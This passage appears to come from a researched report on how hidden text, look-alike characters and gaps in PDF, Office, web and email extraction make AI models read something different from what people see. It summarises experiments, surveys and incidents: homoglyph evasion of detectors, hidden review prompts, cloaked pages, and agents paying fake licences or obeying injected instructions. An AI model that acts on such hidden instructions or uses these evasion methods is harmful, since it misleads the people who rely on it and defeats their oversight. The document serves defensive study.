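Software teams increasingly have a language model review code as well. Unlike a person, a model that receives the stored text gets the characters in the same order as the compiler, so it could notice that the administrator check is inside a comment. But it could instead interpret the odd passage as the program the writer seems to have intended, as the chatbots did with the homework problem, and approve code that the compiler reads differently. The closest published experiments do not settle which of these two things current AI reviewers do.

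In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) applied the four kinds of alteration from "Bad Characters" to solutions for 300 programming exercises. They asked OpenAI models whether each program matched its description and counted "Yes" as the correct answer. A GPT-3.5 model from 2023 answered "Yes" for 1,064 of 1,500 programs with homoglyphs and 656 of 1,500 with reordered text. The newer GPT-4o answered "Yes" for only 51 of 6,000 altered programs across all four kinds.

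Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had a safeguard against special characters, but they concede that their experiment cannot show why it answered "No." The answer may have been correct, because most of the altered programs would probably not have run and so did not match their descriptions as far as a computer was concerned. A Trojan Source program does run, so it is a different test. An overseer who saw only "No" would also not learn what was wrong with the file.

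Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with false comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The comments generally failed to fool the models. But they were in plain sight, so the experiment tested whether models accept false claims, not how they handle direction controls. Teams can already find direction controls with a simple scan that does not use AI.

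### Detectors of AI-written text

Many organizations use automated monitors, such as detectors of AI-written text, to judge content so that a person does not have to read all of it. A teacher who runs an essay through a detector may see normal prose, but homoglyphs, or look-alike letters, can mean that the detector receives different characters from the ones the teacher thinks are there.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, October 2026) measured the effect of homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector caught every unaltered sample. When homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. At 20%, about 60 characters, 41% escaped, and beyond that the effect leveled off. Converting the homoglyphs back to Latin letters before the detector read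 the text reduced the escapes from 41% to 2%.

Another detector in the study works from the verbs in a text. At a substitution rate of 30%, about 70% of the extracted verbs changed. The program usually kept running without an error message, so anyone relying on its verdict would not have known that it had analyzed the wrong words.

This evidence covers only one classifier of an older type, one task, and English text, most of it generated by the Bloomz family of models. The detector's perfect initial score also overstates its accuracy, because at its normal setting it labeled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated. Large language models may do better as monitors, since they often recognize a word despite a foreign letter in it, so the drop to 59% should not be used to estimate their performance.

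## PDF and Office files whose page and extracted text disagree

Even without invisible characters or look-alike letters, a person and a model can read different content in the same PDF or Office file, because these formats keep what they display separate from what an extractor picks up. Job applicants and researchers have used this to influence AI systems that might judge their work.

### Why PDF keeps drawing and text extraction separate

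A PDF stores text as drawing instructions. Each instruction places a series of codes at a position on the page, in a particular font. To display the page, software looks up each code in the font and draws the shape it finds there. To search or copy the text, software needs Unicode characters, which it finds in a different way. According to Liu and Ming, an extractor first looks for a table in the file that maps the codes to characters. If there is none, it tries to work out each character from the font's name for its shape. If that fails too, it treats the code itself as a Unicode code point.

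Software that draws a PDF page uses the shapes in the font, while an ordinary text extractor uses a table that maps character codes to text, and neither checks that the two agree. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage, for example so that a screen reader can speak a word that appears on the page as a decorative drawing. The drawing instructions can come in any order because each has its own position, and the order often reflects how a program built the file rather than how a person reads the page. In most PDFs, the page and the extracted text contain the same words, so people rarely notice that they are produced separately.

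### Four families of gap

Liu and Ming searched for places where a PDF's page and its extracted text disagree. They took a machine-readable version of the PDF standard, had a language model suggest points on which programs might differ, and generated 532 groups of test files. Open-source PDF programs disagreed on 154 of the groups, and in 72 of those the difference was in the extracted text. The researchers then merged cases with the same cause and kept only those in which the page looked stable, which left 25 gaps in four families.

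| Family | Gaps | What the person sees | What the extractor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The original words | Different words, which the file supplies as their text equivalent |
| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing | Words that are in the file but not visible on the page |
| Changed reading order | 3 | Words in their natural order | The same words in the order in which the file stores them |
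| Font decoding | 8 | The correct letters | Characters guessed from incomplete font information |

Hidden text is the largest and best-known category of mismatch. The text may be the same color as its background, lie outside the page or sit on a layer that is switched off. Many extractors still include it because they read the character codes without checking whether a person could see the text.

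Replaced text, changed reading order and font decoding account for 14 of the 25 gaps, and none of them hides text. Everything the file draws is visible on the page, so a filter that deletes invisible text has no effect on them. Changed reading order can distort a document's meaning without altering any words. For example, a person reads a two-column price list across each row, but an extractor that follows the stored order may return the whole left column before the right one, which would separate every product from its price.

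Mismatches caused by font decoding can be harder to recognize. In one test file, the page shows "ABC" but some extractors return "CAB", so a check that only counts characters finds no difference. In another, an extractor combines the character codes in pairs and returns Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of English text. Incomplete font information is also common in files that nobody has tampered with. Scientific papers written with the typesetting system LaTeX often lack the table that maps font codes to characters, and a scanner that Liu and Ming wrote flagged fonts in about 7% of 4,722 academic papers.

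### Results for PDF tools and AI services

Liu and Ming tested the gaps on 16 PDF tools. Ten of them both display pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare each tool's text with the page it displayed, which rules out an unusual choice of viewer as the cause of a mismatch. Adobe Acrobat was exposed to the fewest gaps, 9, and the open-source engine Pdfium to the most, 22. Acrobat's count is somewhat low because in several of the font tests it returned an error or no text, and such failures were not counted as gaps. Among the six tools that only produce text, exposure ranged from 10 gaps for LlamaParse, which is designed for AI applications, to 20 for PyPDF.

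The researchers then built each gap into a realistic one-page document and sent these to seven commercial AI services. In one type of test, the extracted text of a news article contained a false claim, and the model had to summarize the article. In the other, the page showed one answer to a question and the extracted text contained another. The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that misled each service through its programming interface and through its web chat.

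| Model | Programming interface | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model in each column) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

For the programming interfaces, a gap counted if it misled the model at least once in ten calls. A stricter criterion would have changed little, because in 161 of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task where the model was ever wrong, it gave the wrong answer in at least eight of the ten calls. To check whether the models had invented the false claims themselves, the researchers removed the gap from every document and reran the tests with the same visible text and request. None of these 1,260 control runs produced a false claim or answer.

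The counts show how many of the 25 gaps affect each service, not how often it misreads ordinary PDFs. Some gaps may be very rare outside deliberately altered files, so a service exposed to 12 common gaps could make more mistakes than one exposed to 21 rare ones.

A model sometimes notices that text is missing from the page and acts on it anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that was only in the extractable text. Both assistants pointed out that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, and both still solved it. Neither visibly complied with a hidden request in the same file to identify its model. They probably solved the extra problem because it looked like part of the assignment rather than a command. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant,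 so the results show that this can happen but not how often. A teacher reading the full response would see the warning, but a program that collects only the answers might discard it.

### Why the ingestion path matters more than the model

Liu and Ming's comparisons suggest that an organization can learn little from a model's name about what its AI system reads in a PDF. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in capability, but all three were exposed to exactly the same 15 gaps. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic prepares PDFs in the same way for all of them.

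The same model can be exposed to a different number of gaps depending on the service used to access it. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Three of the four gaps that disappeared involved text that was off the page or too small to see, and the fourth involved reading order. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, was exposed to 15 gaps through both Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

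OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The three closed gaps were the same three types of off-page or tiny text that Azure had removed for the older GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming therefore infer that the drop came from a change to OpenAI's software that prepares the PDF, not from a better model. The inference is reasonable, although only OpenAI could confirm it. Gaps involving replaced text persisted in every version.

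A model can be exposed to more or fewer gaps in its web chat than through its programming interface, so a company that tests only one doesn't learn how the model will perform for staff who use the other. Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to four more gaps in the chat than through the interface. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 through the interface and none in the chat, apparently because its chat read short documents as page images.

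Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem either. Liu and Ming examined two popular applications for local models, Ollama and LM Studio, by checking the text that reached the model rather than the model's answers. In Ollama, text that differed from the page reached the model for 16 gaps, and in LM Studio for 17. Both applications kept out some of the replaced text, but only because their extractors do not support the accessibility feature it relies on.

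Users normally cannot inspect the extracted text, but they can learn about the ingestion path indirectly because extractors produce different output. A four-page test document produced a different combination of outputs in each of the 16 PDF tools. An auditor could upload such a document to a commercial service and infer what kind of extractor it uses, though not the exact program, because the service may clean up or divide the text afterwards. The service's own account may not be enough to identify the extractor. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed the name of a PDF library it was using, but its final answer was inconsistent with that library's output.

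### What Office files store and what they show

Office files separate content from display even more than PDFs do. Word stores headers, footers and footnotes apart from the main text. PowerPoint stores each text box with its coordinates, and the format's specification defines no order for reading them. Comments, speaker notes, image descriptions and chart labels have their own places in the file. Users rarely learn which of these places an extractor reads.

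Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors by placing a unique marker in each location that can hold text, which Li calls a channel, and then searching the output for the markers. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from the default view in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. In 19 of these, an extractor returned content that a person would not see, and in 12 an extractor dropped content that a person would see.

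PowerPoint extractors mostly add content that viewers don't see, including hidden slides, text beyond the edge of the slide and the names of shapes. Markitdown, a converter from Microsoft, exposed nine kinds of unseen content. Word extractors mostly leave out content that readers can see. Two of the six that Li tested dropped six kinds, including footers, footnotes and text boxes. Omissions can be more dangerous than additions, because an overseer can check a false claim in a summary, but nothing in the summary shows that a warning is missing.

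Extractors can also distort the content they include. Li made a slide with four text boxes in two rows, which anyone would read left to right, top to bottom. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the boxes in a different order. Two followed the order in the file, and two sorted strictly by vertical position, so a box raised slightly above its neighbour came first. In Word, all six extractors joined the stored fragments of a word into one. This is normally correct, since Word often splits words during editing, but it can produce a wrong word if one of the fragments is hidden.

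The table gives the fuller counts from Li's 2,229 ordinary files, which came from public collections, mainly government documents and open data.

| File type | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel (917 files) | Number format that materially changes a displayed value | 7% |
| | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| | Cell comment | 5% |
| | Hidden row | 5% |
| Word (1,000 files) | Footer | 56% |
| | Header | 24% |
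| | Footnote | 13% |
| | Text box | 12% |
| | Hidden text | 7% |
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes | 71% |
| | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| | Hidden slide | 1% |

These figures measure only how often a gap could arise. Many footers contain just a page number, which a summary can omit without losing anything important. Private business files may also differ from those that governments publish. Still, given these figures, a company that processes thousands of Office files will probably encounter unintended gaps.

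### Five documents and eight AI products

Li built five documents to test deployed products and, in October 2026, gave each document ten times to each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. In 64% of the 400 trials, the product adopted the misleading reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

| Document | The person sees | The extracted text contains | Share of trials in which the product was misled |
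|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | No security certification | A claim of certification | 65% |
| Equipment manual | A pressure limit of 80 psi in the footer | No limit | 58% |
| Spreadsheet | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Slide with a contract clause | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
| Audit finding | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

The contract slide contains the same three words in both views, but in a different order, which moves the duty to cover losses from one party to the other. The spreadsheet also has no hidden content. It was the most effective of the five, misleading seven of the eight products in at least nine out of ten trials.

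Every product failed completely on at least one document. Gemini was wrong in all 50 of its trials, Microsoft's Copilot CLI in 86%, Codex in 82%, and the Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot chat assistants in 80% each. ChatGPT was wrong in 40%, Claude Code in 24% and Google's coding agent Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity seem to have done better because they inspected the file more closely. Li notes that both did much better than the chat assistants from the same companies, which again suggests that the ingestion path matters. But OpenAI's Codex did much worse than ChatGPT, so a coding agent is not safer just because it can open the file in several ways.

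Different prompts also weaken the comparison between chat assistants and coding agents. The assistants received only a request to summarize the file, while the agents received a question or task suited to each document. An agent asked for the total amount due may look at a cell more carefully than it would for a general summary. The overall rate of 64% comes from five documents that Li designed to be misleading, each submitted many times, so it does not estimate how often the products misread ordinary files.

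### A test that changed only the text

The product tests cannot show where an error began because the companies do not reveal what their extractors return. Li avoided this problem in the invoice test by changing only the extracted text. Li ran the same test on the compliance report, the manual and the audit finding.

With the text from the misleading documents, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 reported the false certification, said that the manual stated no pressure limit and called the transfer unauthorized in all ten trials. With the clean text, every answer matched what a person would see. The test excluded the contract slide because the order of its extracted text depends on the extractor.

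This is strong evidence that the extracted text alone can cause the error. A model cannot report a limit it never received, however well it reasons. But the models were told to use only the extracted text and had no access to the file, so the experiment does not show that a model without those restrictions would always fail.

The choice of model did matter in Li's test of Notion, a document application that lets users choose among several models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text alone, and each was wrong in all 50 trials. Grok 4.6 was never wrong, because it also checked an image of the rendered document. A model acting as an agent helps determine what it reads, whereas in a fixed extraction system the vendor determines this.

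### Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in manuscripts on arXiv, where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication. The researchers expected that some peer reviewers would upload the manuscripts to a chatbot and ask for an assessment. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts with such instructions, one more than Nikkei Asia had.

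The instructions were in white or microscopic text. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three outlined the desired review in detail, including which strengths to emphasize and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The wording was often nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin regards 18 as a minimum, because authors could include the text during review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

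Lin rejects the defense that the hidden instructions were a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin argues that a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't help the author, such as a request to review a completely different paper, but all the instructions Lin found favored the manuscript. They may still have come from careless imitation rather than a worked-out plan, and Lin classes them as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabricating data.

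It is unclear how much such text helps an author. Lin cites experiments in which manipulating manuscripts raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction from one of the real manuscripts and found no clear effect. The model still listed negative points, and its review was already very favorable without the hidden text, which left little room for improvement.

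In July 2025, Lin found no hidden instructions in peer-reviewed papers or on the other preprint sites searched, including SSRN. But Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained one. The publisher told the press that the article had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

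Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research papers, found another case in a preprint on SSRN. The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny letters exactly the same color as the graph. Brown opened the PDF, searched for "ignore" and zoomed in on the match. Retraction Watch reports that the journal version lacks the text, which fits Lin's suspicion that published papers reveal only some of the cases. The search worked because PDF viewers search the extractable text, including words the reader cannot see. It would not find a hidden false claim unless the reader knew which words to look for.

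### Résumés and court filings

The largest count of hidden text in real documents comes from job applications. Mohan Zhang of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and colleagues analyzed 196,682 résumés from the recruitment service hireEZ. They detected hidden text meant to influence selection in 2,030 (about 1%), according to studio pahoo's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study.

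In more than 90% of these résumés, applicants had hidden lists of skills, work experience, qualifications or phrases from the job advertisement rather than commands, apparently to match the software's criteria. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, describes the same finding as hidden instructions, which is misleading in most cases. A defense that checks only for commands would miss most of what Zhang and colleagues found. Hidden skills can work without a language model following any instruction, since they also mislead older software that only counts keywords.

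The practice is older than the current generation of chatbots. In the data covering the longest period, the detection rate was about 0.6 to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The decline in late 2025 does not support Nordqvist's report that the trend is spreading rapidly. As studio pahoo notes, the study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job, and some of the detections were false. Some of the hidden text may also list skills the applicants really have. Even then, the recruiter who opens the résumé cannot see why the software ranked the applicant highly.

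Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt, report that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions to AI systems in court filings and hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that a judge's summarizing tool could receive guidance from one party that the judge never sees. The other party normally has the right to answer every argument but cannot answer one it doesn't know about.

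### Conferences that hide text themselves

In 2026, organizers of scientific conferences began to use the same gap to enforce their rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. Nobody who strongly preferred to use a model was assigned to the ban. To check compliance, the organizers added hidden instructions to the PDF of every submission for any language model writing a review to include two particular phrases (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

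The organizers drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. That gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use the assigned pair by accident. If a review happens to contain ten phrases from the list, those ten form 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the assigned pair is about 45 in 14 billion, or 3 in a billion. Because the draw is random, this chance can be calculated without guessing how people write. The organizers put the probability of even one false match across all reviews under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

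The method identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted those reviews. It requires some authors to review other papers in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were such authors. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the rule.

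The organizers acknowledge that the method is easy to defeat and that people knew about it for almost the entire review period. It mainly catches reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the form unchanged. In tests before the submission deadline, most of the models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and the organizers suspect that the result depended partly on how a model read the PDF. If AI companies close the gap between what the page shows and what their models read, the conferences will no longer be able to use this method.

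A survey suggests that many violations went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. If that share applies to everyone under the ban, the 506 detected reviewers would be all of the violators only if the ban covered at most about 2,250 of the conference's more than 17,000 reviewers. The comparison is rough because the survey was voluntary and some respondents may have used a model only to polish sentences, which the hidden text would not necessarily reveal.

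NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, also hid text in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told the magazine that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

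The ICML text meets Lin's test for a genuine trap because the requested phrases do not favor the author. But a reviewer who finds hidden text in a PDF cannot easily tell who put it there. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word, which made the NeurIPS text visible. He at first rejected a paper because the text seemed to be the authors' attempt to cheat, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading an online discussion of it. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the papers, but Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers without learning where the text came from.

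## Web pages and e-mails with text that only machines read

A web page, like a PDF, can contain text that people never see. The page stores its text separately from the rules for displaying it, and many programs that prepare pages for a language model read the text and ignore the rules. Most e-mails use the same format as web pages, so they have the same problem.

### How a browser decides what to show

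A page arrives as HTML, a text format in which tags mark headings, paragraphs, links and images. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements and works out how each one should look from style rules, which usually come with the page. These rules set colour, size and position, and can also stop the browser from drawing an element. Scripts, small programs that come with the page, may add or remove elements while it loads.

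Many extractors keep the words between the HTML tags and discard the style rules, so the extracted text includes paragraphs that the browser never displays, with nothing to distinguish them from visible ones. An extractor that doesn't run scripts can also miss visible content. If a script loads a product's price, the person sees the price but the model may not receive it.

Most hidden text on the web is there for good reasons. Menus and FAQ answers are often hidden until someone clicks to open them, and some labels exist only for screen readers. Marketing e-mails often contain an invisible first line that the inbox shows as a preview. Many e-mails also include a plain-text version alongside the HTML version that the mail program normally shows, and the two don't have to match.

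### Where unseen text can sit

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested which kinds of hidden text reach AI models, using a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Five were invisible to a reader: one in a comment, one in an image description, one in a block that the page's style rules kept from displaying, one in white text on a white background, and one in a single-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note. The comment and the image description never reached a model, because the extractor kept only ordinary text. The other four did, with nothing to distinguish them from the text about collection days.

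Other ways of passing a page to a model give different results. Some send the HTML itself. Many browser agents, which operate a browser for the user, instead receive a structured snapshot of the page similar to what a screen reader uses.

| Place | Normal purpose | Does it usually reach a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the styling hides | Menus, folded sections, labels for screen readers | Yes, if the extractor ignores styling |
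| Comments in the HTML | Notes between programmers | Only if the model receives the HTML |
| Image descriptions | Access for people who cannot see the images | Often in snapshots and HTML, less often in plain text |
| Metadata and structured data | Link previews and facts for search engines | Mostly only if the model receives the HTML |
| Response headers, which the server sends ahead of the page | Technical information for the browser | Rarely |

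Invisible Unicode characters can sit in any of these places, and they survive even in text that the browser does draw.

### Fonts that draw a different letter

A web page can supply its own font, and the browser draws whatever shape that font assigns to each stored code point. If the font draws an "n" where the file stores a "t", the reader sees a word that is not in the file, while an extractor returns the stored word. Unlike a PDF, a web page has no separate table for text extraction, so the extractor's output is correct.

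Websites also use this freedom for honest purposes, such as drawing icons, and some scramble the digits of their prices to stop other companies from copying them automatically. A check for hidden text finds nothing, as with replaced text in PDFs. A suspicious reader can copy a passage into a plain text editor, which shows the stored characters in a normal font.

### Pages served only to AI visitors

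A server can also send different visitors different pages from the same URL. Each request carries the visitor's IP address and usually the name of the program that made it, and some AI services identify themselves. Sites routinely use this information to send a phone a smaller page or a reader in France a French one. The same method can give an AI agent a page that no person receives, a practice known as cloaking.

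An overseer who checks the model's work by opening the link cannot detect cloaking, even by reading the HTML carefully, because the site sends the overseer a different file. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that their large survey of the web could not detect such pages, since a site can send ordinary crawlers the harmless version. We therefore can't learn from such surveys how common these pages are.

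### From search rankings to actions

Hidden text on the web is much older than language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that people used white-on-white text to manipulate search engines. Site owners filled a page with popular search terms in the same colour as the background, which could raise the page in the results without spoiling its appearance. Search companies came to treat this as spam.

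Hidden text could only make a search engine rank a page too high. A person still had to click on the page and could see that it was useless. A language model may repeat the hidden claim in an answer that the person reads instead of the page, and an agent can act on hidden text by paying a bill or forwarding a message. Whoever hides the text also no longer needs to guess how a ranking formula works, because a model can follow a request in ordinary language.

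### What surveys of the web have found

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for hidden and visible prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The company first searched for typical phrases, but most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so it had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was part of the page's subject matter. People then reviewed the results.

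Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some promoted their businesses, and some tried to keep AI systems away. One owner tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete a user's files, but it judged them unsophisticated and thought the commands were unlikely to work.

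Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. These came from only 285 hosts, because a site owner who adds an instruction often adds it to every page. Two services that scan Internet servers supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387.

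More than half of that total, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly with requests for random or endless output. Protecting personal information or copyrighted work was the purpose of 4,093, exposing automated visitors of 3,096, improving somebody's reputation of 1,521, and extracting secrets of only 13. An instruction could fall into several categories. Site operators had written about four-fifths of the cases in the Common Crawl data themselves, so text planted by strangers was a small part of the problem. The practice also lasts, since 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then.

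Khodayari and colleagues classify seven in eight of the 15,387 instructions as invisible. But 7,887 of them were in response headers, which a typical text extractor never processes. The 4,608 instructions in page bodies are more relevant to what models receive. By January 2026 many of these had disappeared, perhaps because the page had changed or the site treated automated browsers differently. Of the 2,939 the researchers could still examine, they classified 92% as invisible. The most common causes were low contrast, other elements covering the text, and placement outside the visible part of the window.

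That share may be somewhat too high. The contrast test used the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend, and many people can read text slightly below it. Text outside the window may also come into view when a reader scrolls. However, the test did not check for deceptive fonts, so it would count text disguised by such a font as visible.

Both surveys looked only for instructions, so they would have missed a hidden false price or an invented safety certificate.

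### How often models obey the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also took 100 different instructions from the pages they had found and tested them on 13 models. They gave each model each page in four forms and asked for a summary each time, which made 5,200 runs, and they read every answer.

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
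| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form, probably because it removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden. With HTML, a model can notice that the sentence was in a comment or an invisible block. The longer forms look safer partly because they were too long for some models, which then produced no summary.

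The rate for plain text may also understate the danger. Extraction removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions presumably never reached the models as plain text. If so, the models followed a larger share of the instructions they received.

Small open models were the most susceptible, following the instruction in 8% of runs when it was in plain text. The two closed models followed an instruction in 0.6% of their runs across all four forms and pointed one out in 25%. In six runs, a model recognized the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models were only asked to write a summary, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

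Saxton's agents had the means to act, including a command line and e-mail. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the system gave the correct price, reported the four instructions it had received as untrusted text, and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page and one home system, and Saxton does not rely on the model to refuse such instructions in future.

### Websites that ask agents for money

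In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the manual for a piece of programming software. Text outside the visible page, and structured data meant for search engines, presented a $3 licence as the normal way to fix an error. An agent looking for help with a programming task could pay for the licence and receive a fake key.

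Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors, and Zscaler does not report a run without the hidden text. The result therefore shows that the site as a whole could deceive an agent, but not how much the hidden text contributed.

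The second site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency investments. Its hidden text claimed that the site was the official address and should rank first. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other sources but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, says that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish this. Zscaler names no victim, and the payments it documents took place in its own test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks.

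### Hidden text in e-mail

The most common hidden text in phishing e-mails seems to be harmless prose. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), another AI-written entry, reports that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing e-mails padded with harmless text that the recipient could not see. The padding contains no instructions. It makes the whole message look more ordinary to a filter, as did the invisible characters that broke up suspicious words in the business-loan e-mails.

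Other senders address the filter directly. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with a hidden request to classify the message as harmless. It is unclear how well either method works. Wescott, of the e-mail security company Sublime Security, told IT Brew about a few dozen unique cases of hidden innocent text in one week, but added, "We did not see it work."

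AI assistants that summarize a person's inbox are a newer target. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported prompts hidden in harmless-looking e-mails, and on 7 October 2026 the company published an analysis of a campaign aimed at both the recipient and the assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample looked like internal mail and had a locked attachment, with the password in the message. If the recipient ignored the message, hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as urgent.

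Barracuda lists comments, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters as common hiding places. Some of these attempts may fail because many extractors drop comments before the text reaches a model. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no confirmed victim.

The clearest example of an attempt to make an e-mail agent act is an invoice-fraud campaign that Sublime Security reported on 26 October 2026, according to its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages, which Sublime observed on 22 October. They contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company, and used the names of the recipient company's founders or chief executives. Most went to financial controllers, with an invented earlier conversation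 and a discount that was about to expire.

Besides this visible content, the e-mails contained an instruction that the controller could not see. It told an AI agent to forward the message, with its invoice, to another address at the same company. The attacker apparently hoped that the invoice would then enter the normal process for paying bills. Forwarding an invoice is routine, so an agent might do it without asking, and the colleague who received it would see only a normal invoice from a trusted mailbox.

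When Sublime tested several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it. A model that never mentions the text may not have received it, or may have received it and left it out of its response, and only the second case is dangerous. Trent reports no case of an agent forwarding an invoice outside these tests, or of a company paying one.

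Specialists mostly agree that these attacks seem uncommon. Paubox, which sells e-mail security, cites an estimate that hidden text aimed at AI filters appears in under 1% of observed phishing traffic. Steve Wilson, a security expert interviewed by ReversingLabs, sees signs of experiments and of tools for sale, but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in e-mail. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have little reason to play them down. But a victim whose agent obeyed invisible text might never discover the cause, so the lack of confirmed losses is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ordinary fraud.

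### Tests of browser agents

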